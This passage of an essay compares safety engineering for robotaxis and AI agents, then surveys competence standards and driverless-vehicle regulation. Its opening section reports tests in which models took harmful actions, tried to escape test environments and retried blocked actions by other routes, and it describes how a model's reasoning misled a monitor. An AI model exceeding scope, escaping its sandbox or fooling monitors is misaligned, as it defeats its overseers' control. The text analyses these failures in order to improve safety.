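Some safety engineering methods transfer to AI agents almost unchanged. Engineers can test whether a network connection is open much as they would test a valve, regardless of which model will later use it. They can also give an agent a safe way to stop and assign one named person to confirm the setup.

The system boundary is harder to define for an agent with an internet connection than for a robotaxi, because the agent can affect systems anywhere, while a robotaxi can hurt only people near it. The agent's surroundings can also change while the test stays the same. Somebody might register a fictional company's name as a real domain months after Irregular checked it, so checking only when the test is designed isn't enough. Roads change too, but those changes don't usually put a real target where the test's designers assumed there was none.

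An agent's behaviour also changes with training. Anthropic tested several models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one test, the model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the environment |
|---|---|---|
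| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. But the differences are large, and a model that does well on one test can do worse on the other. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures. A fault tree needs a reasonably stable failure rate, and no such rate carries over from one model version to the next.

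A change in training can also be hard to assess. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained to accept failure when a task was impossible. The other version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers this a mistake. Engineers have to repeat the behavioural tests as well as the hazard analysis after a change in training, because no number describes its effect in the way that Boeing's specification showed how much further MCAS would move the stabiliser.

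Analysts using STPA also examine a controller's model of its surroundings. Uber's logs recorded how the car had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment. A language model's written reasoning is a less reliable record, and it can mislead other safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

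The old principle that a monitor should be independent of what it monitors therefore applies here too. But seeing the model's reasoning can help a monitor. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, would probably catch more than either alone.

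Unlike worn brakes, agents also search for gaps in the barriers meant to stop them. When researchers simulated blocking Mythos 5's actions, it often tried a similar action another way, though the blocks usually caught that too. A barrier that stops 99% of single attempts may therefore stop a much smaller share of agents that can keep trying for 30 hours.

Investigators can rerun software's decisions under different conditions, which is an advantage over studying human ones. Anthropic's researchers could return a model to the moment before a harmful action, change one piece of evidence and watch what it did, as many times as they liked. After the Tempe crash, no one could test whether the operator would have braked if an alert had sounded a second earlier.

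## Rules that require safety competence

Anthropic and Irregular could decide for themselves who was qualified to judge that a test environment was sealed. In older industries such as nuclear power, railways and cars, standards require companies to show that the people making such decisions are competent and that somebody independent has checked their work. Governments are now working out how much of this to demand from developers of automated driving systems.

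### Competence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and software systems that perform safety functions, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. The first edition of IEC 61508, from 1998, covered competence only in an advisory annex, but the second edition, from 2010, made it a requirement. Everyone responsible for a system's safety must have training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications that suit their duties, and the company must document this.

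To decide what is suitable for a job, the company has to consider how bad a failure would be, how new the design is, how closely someone will supervise the person, and whether the person's earlier experience is relevant. The standard lists knowledge of safety engineering separately from knowledge of the technology, so expertise in neural networks would not be enough for somebody who analyses the hazards of a robotaxi. This directly contradicts the general-ability argument, although the standard cites no evidence that both kinds of knowledge are needed.

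The clause is also easy to satisfy on paper. It doesn't specify an exam, degree or licence, so the company writes its own criteria and judges its own staff. A company that believes talent is enough can write criteria that reflect that belief, and probably only an outsider would object.

IEC 61508 sets rules for who may assess the finished work. It grades safety functions from 1 to 4 by how reliable they have to be. An independent person can assess a function at grade 1, but grade 4 requires a separate organisation. At grades 2 and 3, the assessor needs more independence if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

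### Who may review a HARA

ISO 26262 deals with competence in one general sentence, which requires skills and qualifications that match each person's responsibilities. It also requires a safety manager for each project and a culture that supports safety, neither of which Uber's test group could easily have shown without a safety division. Its rules on independent review are more specific:

| Level | Who may do the review |
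|---|---|
| I1 | Anyone except the author of the work |
| I2 | Somebody outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Somebody independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

For most reviews, the required level of independence rises with the ASIL. The final assessment of a product's functional safety requires I3 at ASIL D and I2 at ASIL C, and is only recommended at ASIL B. But the review of the HARA requires I3 whatever the resulting grade, even QM.

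This exception makes sense because the HARA determines how strict everything else will be. If review depended on the grade, a team that wrongly rated a deadly hazard as QM would also exempt itself from the review that could catch the mistake. Something similar happened with the 737 MAX, where a "major" rating removed the protection against single failures.

An I3 reviewer can still work for the same company, and may be independent without having the relevant expertise. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from official guidance, so an independent reviewer with no background in human factors might well have accepted it.

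### What an independent assessor has to show

Some industries, especially in the UK, use an independent safety assessor, who judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. The Institution of Engineering and Technology publishes guidance on who can do this job, ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013). It divides competence into technical skill, behaviour and knowledge. The pairing of requirements with evidence in this table is only an example:

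| Type | Something the assessor must be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Check what people say in interviews against records and measurements, and follow up clues to possible problems | Past audits, or an auditing course with an exam |
| Behaviour | Notice when somebody is compromising the assessor's independence, and act on it | The employer's own review of past assessments |
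| Knowledge | Understand the technology, the law and standards such as ISO 26262 | A unit of a master's degree in safety, or work on a standards committee |

Training is useful evidence of competence but not sufficient by itself. Assessors should know the limits of their own competence and not overstate it. They don't necessarily have to know how to run a HAZOP, for example, but they should understand one well enough to judge it.

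The working group borrows three levels of competence from an older guide. A supervised practitioner knows enough to work under supervision. A practitioner has shown enough experience to work alone. An expert also understands why people do things a certain way, knows how systems have failed in the past, and can handle novel situations. SFIA's *Safety engineering*, part of a general skills framework for digital jobs, describes a similar progression, from helping to document a hazard analysis at level 2 to taking full responsibility for one at level 6.

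Suppose a company wants an assessor for a robotaxi. An excellent machine-learning engineer would understand the technology better than most candidates, but might never have audited anything or read a safety case critically, and would probably start as a supervised practitioner. A railway assessor with 20 years of experience would know how to audit, but experience with signals transfers only partly to neural networks. The framework allows a team to meet the requirements together, which is probably the realistic option here.

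The working group notes that buyers don't usually specify behavioural requirements when they hire an assessor. This is a weakness, because an assessor who gives way under pressure is of little use, however well qualified, and the pressure may come from the buyers.

### Skills that projects could not name

The assessor framework predates the robotaxi business and doesn't mention machine learning. In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, a University of York discussion paper, Osborne and Nicholson call the existing competence frameworks "not fit for purpose" for technologies such as autonomous systems. They argue that since the 1990s, safety assurance has largely meant showing that a system conforms to standards written for conventional software. With autonomous systems, engineers have to work out for themselves what is good enough and defend that judgement, which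 requires more critical thinking than checking conformity.

The claim that autonomous systems have no suitable standards is slightly overstated, since UL 4600 already existed and ISO/PAS 8800 has since come out. But engineers still have to choose and justify their own thresholds under these newer documents, as SMIRK's developers did, so they still need specialised safety skills.

Osborne and Nicholson's most striking evidence comes from York's research programme on autonomy. Every quarter, the programme asked the teams on its demonstrator projects what knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required. Most could not answer, even with prompting and support. Osborne and Nicholson don't say how many projects there were or give examples of the answers, so this is a report of experience rather than a measurement.

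The result could mean that the project teams lacked the skills, or that they had skills they couldn't describe. Either explanation is a problem for IEC 61508, which relies on companies to write their own competence criteria. Someone who thinks general ability is enough could reply that it is unreasonable for the law to require specialised skills that even the developers can't name. That objection is stronger against a detailed list of required skills than against independent review, because a reviewer can find a bad assumption even if no one has agreed on what to call the skill.

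Training is also scarce. Osborne and Nicholson searched prospectuses from the UK, Europe and North America and found only two universities, Hertfordshire and York, that taught the safety of technologies such as autonomous systems beyond an introductory level. York had room for 20 students a year. Osborne and Nicholson teach at York, so they have an interest in the shortage, and prospectuses don't cover training inside companies. Even so, 20 places is very few for an industry.

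They also cite research that gives technical skills a half-life of about two and a half years, and ask whether engineers should have to renew titles such as Chartered Engineer every five years. At that rate, only a quarter of an engineer's technical skills would still be current at renewal. The short half-life fits badly with their observation that the core methods of safety assurance have hardly changed in 20 years. Regular renewal seems more useful for an assessor's knowledge of machine learning than for the ability to read a fault tree.

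### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they will do this with a safety management system and a safety case that the relevant authority reviews. They must also accept audits of their safety processes and keep monitoring the cars in service.

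The rules rely on these more than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a technology whose dangerous situations nobody can list in advance, but the result then depends heavily on who reads the safety case. An official can check a braking distance with a tape measure, but would need something like an independent assessor's skills to spot that a detector fails on people in work clothes, as SMIRK's did.

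The forum approved the same requirements under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

The 1958 version also sets competence requirements for approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these requirements also bind countries that accept another country's approval, the UK representative answered that they bind only the authority that grants it. This division is sensible, but a manufacturer that can choose where to apply might pick the least demanding authority, and its cars could then drive in every country that applies the regulation.

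The regulation is not yet in force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties object before then. There are 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to stop it, which seems unlikely because the vote in June was unanimous.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and that company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations competently. The competence requirement therefore applies to the company, not to named engineers.

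The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. A company that failed to say in its crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, as Cruise did, could be prosecuted.

Most of the detail will come in regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report shaped the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case, but the Act itself does not require one. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

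### US rulemaking and the Cybercab

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. There is no approval step, but the agency can investigate afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. These competencies apply to the vehicle, not to the people who build it. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes.

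This approach is the closest of the three to the general-ability argument, because it doesn't matter who built the car or how, as long as the car passes. It also avoids a lot of paperwork. A test for stopping at school buses could have caught Waymo's defect if the company had to repeat it for every software release. But a test covers only hazards that the regulator has thought of, and before October 2023 few regulators would have written one for a pedestrian trapped under the car.

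NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings in a year to revise its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes that the old standards stay in force until the revisions are complete.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car. One standard, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes.

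The robotaxi company Zoox had instead applied for an exemption for its own vehicle without a steering wheel, and received it in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, a limit that Tesla avoids if its certification stands. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that he sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies (quoted in Outlook Business, *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*).

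NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline, but that the public version of its response contains no answers. Tesla asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential, and the only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. By early November, NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

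A safety case can contain trade secrets too, so confidentiality alone isn't a serious fault. The larger problem is that the law limits what NHTSA can ask at this stage. Even if Tesla could justify every line of its certification, the public would know that the Cybercab's equipment complies, but not whether anyone competent had looked for ways its software could hurt people. Tesla may have done that work, but the certification doesn't require it.

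| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Safety case | Safety management system | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation, 1958 agreement | Approved; due in force at the end of January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN global regulation, 1998 agreement | Approved; each country decides how to adopt it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the country adopts that part |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with most of the scheme still to start | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
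| Existing US federal standards | In force | No | No | No, but NHTSA can investigate |
| Planned US behavioural tests | NHTSA is preparing them | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The US could still move towards the UN model. It supported the global regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing.

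### Is there evidence that any of this works?

Engineers often argue that safety-critical software is fit for use because it conforms to a standard, but hardly anyone knows whether the standards work. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made this criticism in a 2015 report on a workshop about such standards. They call this reliance on standards an unplanned experiment, because nobody is collecting the data needed to determine the result.

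A planned experiment would be very large. Suppose that 1% of systems built without a standard eventually cause a fatal accident, and that following the standard halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

systems in each group, and would have to persuade half the developers to ignore the standard.

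In a 2019 paper, Drew Rae and David Provan, who study safety as an occupation, separate "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out in the name of safety, from the "safety of work", which is whether the operation hurts people. Organisations have other reasons to do safety work, such as satisfying a regulator or reassuring themselves, so it can continue for years without making anything safer. Rae, Provan and two colleagues had earlier described "safety clutter", the duplicated forms and over-detailed procedures that people keep adding and rarely remove. In another paper, which Osborne and Nicholson quote, Provan, Rae and Sidney Dekker concede that there is no agreed understanding of the knowledge and skills a safety professional needs.

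The worst documented example is probably the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. It nominally had every safeguard that the assessor framework recommends. BAE Systems, a large and experienced aerospace company, had recently written its safety case, and a second firm, QinetiQ, had served as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and QinetiQ had approved the work without properly checking it.

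### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the standards can fairly say that the lack of evidence for them doesn't show that they fail. Given the sample size above, almost no measure against rare disasters could be shown to work, including ones that nobody doubts. Defenders can also point to aviation's safety record, although it can't show how much the standards contributed.

The best experimental support comes from ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. California randomly selects some companies in dangerous industries for safety inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, and reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. Inspecting a workshop differs greatly from reviewing a neural network, but the result is good evidence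 that outside checks can be more than paperwork. No comparable study exists for certificates of personal competence. The Stuttgart experiment with students suggests that methods matter, but it doesn't show that certified people have fewer accidents.

In his review of the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that the people who run the aircraft could understand and use them. Rae and Provan also argue for checking what each safety activity changes rather than abandoning safety work. A reviewer could apply that test to a robotaxi by asking which design decisions the hazard analysis altered. If it altered none, either the design was unusually good from the start or the developer wrote the analysis after making those decisions.

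This evidence supports independent review more strongly than it supports requiring particular qualifications, but it supports both less strongly than the standards' confident wording suggests. The new rules could provide better evidence. From 2027, similar robotaxis may be driving under the UN regulation in some countries and under self-certification in the US, and the regulation's monitoring requirements will produce data. Comparing the two groups won't fully isolate the regulation's effect, because a company that writes a safety case for Europe will presumably apply what it learns to its American cars, and Waymo already writes safety cases although no federal rule requires them.
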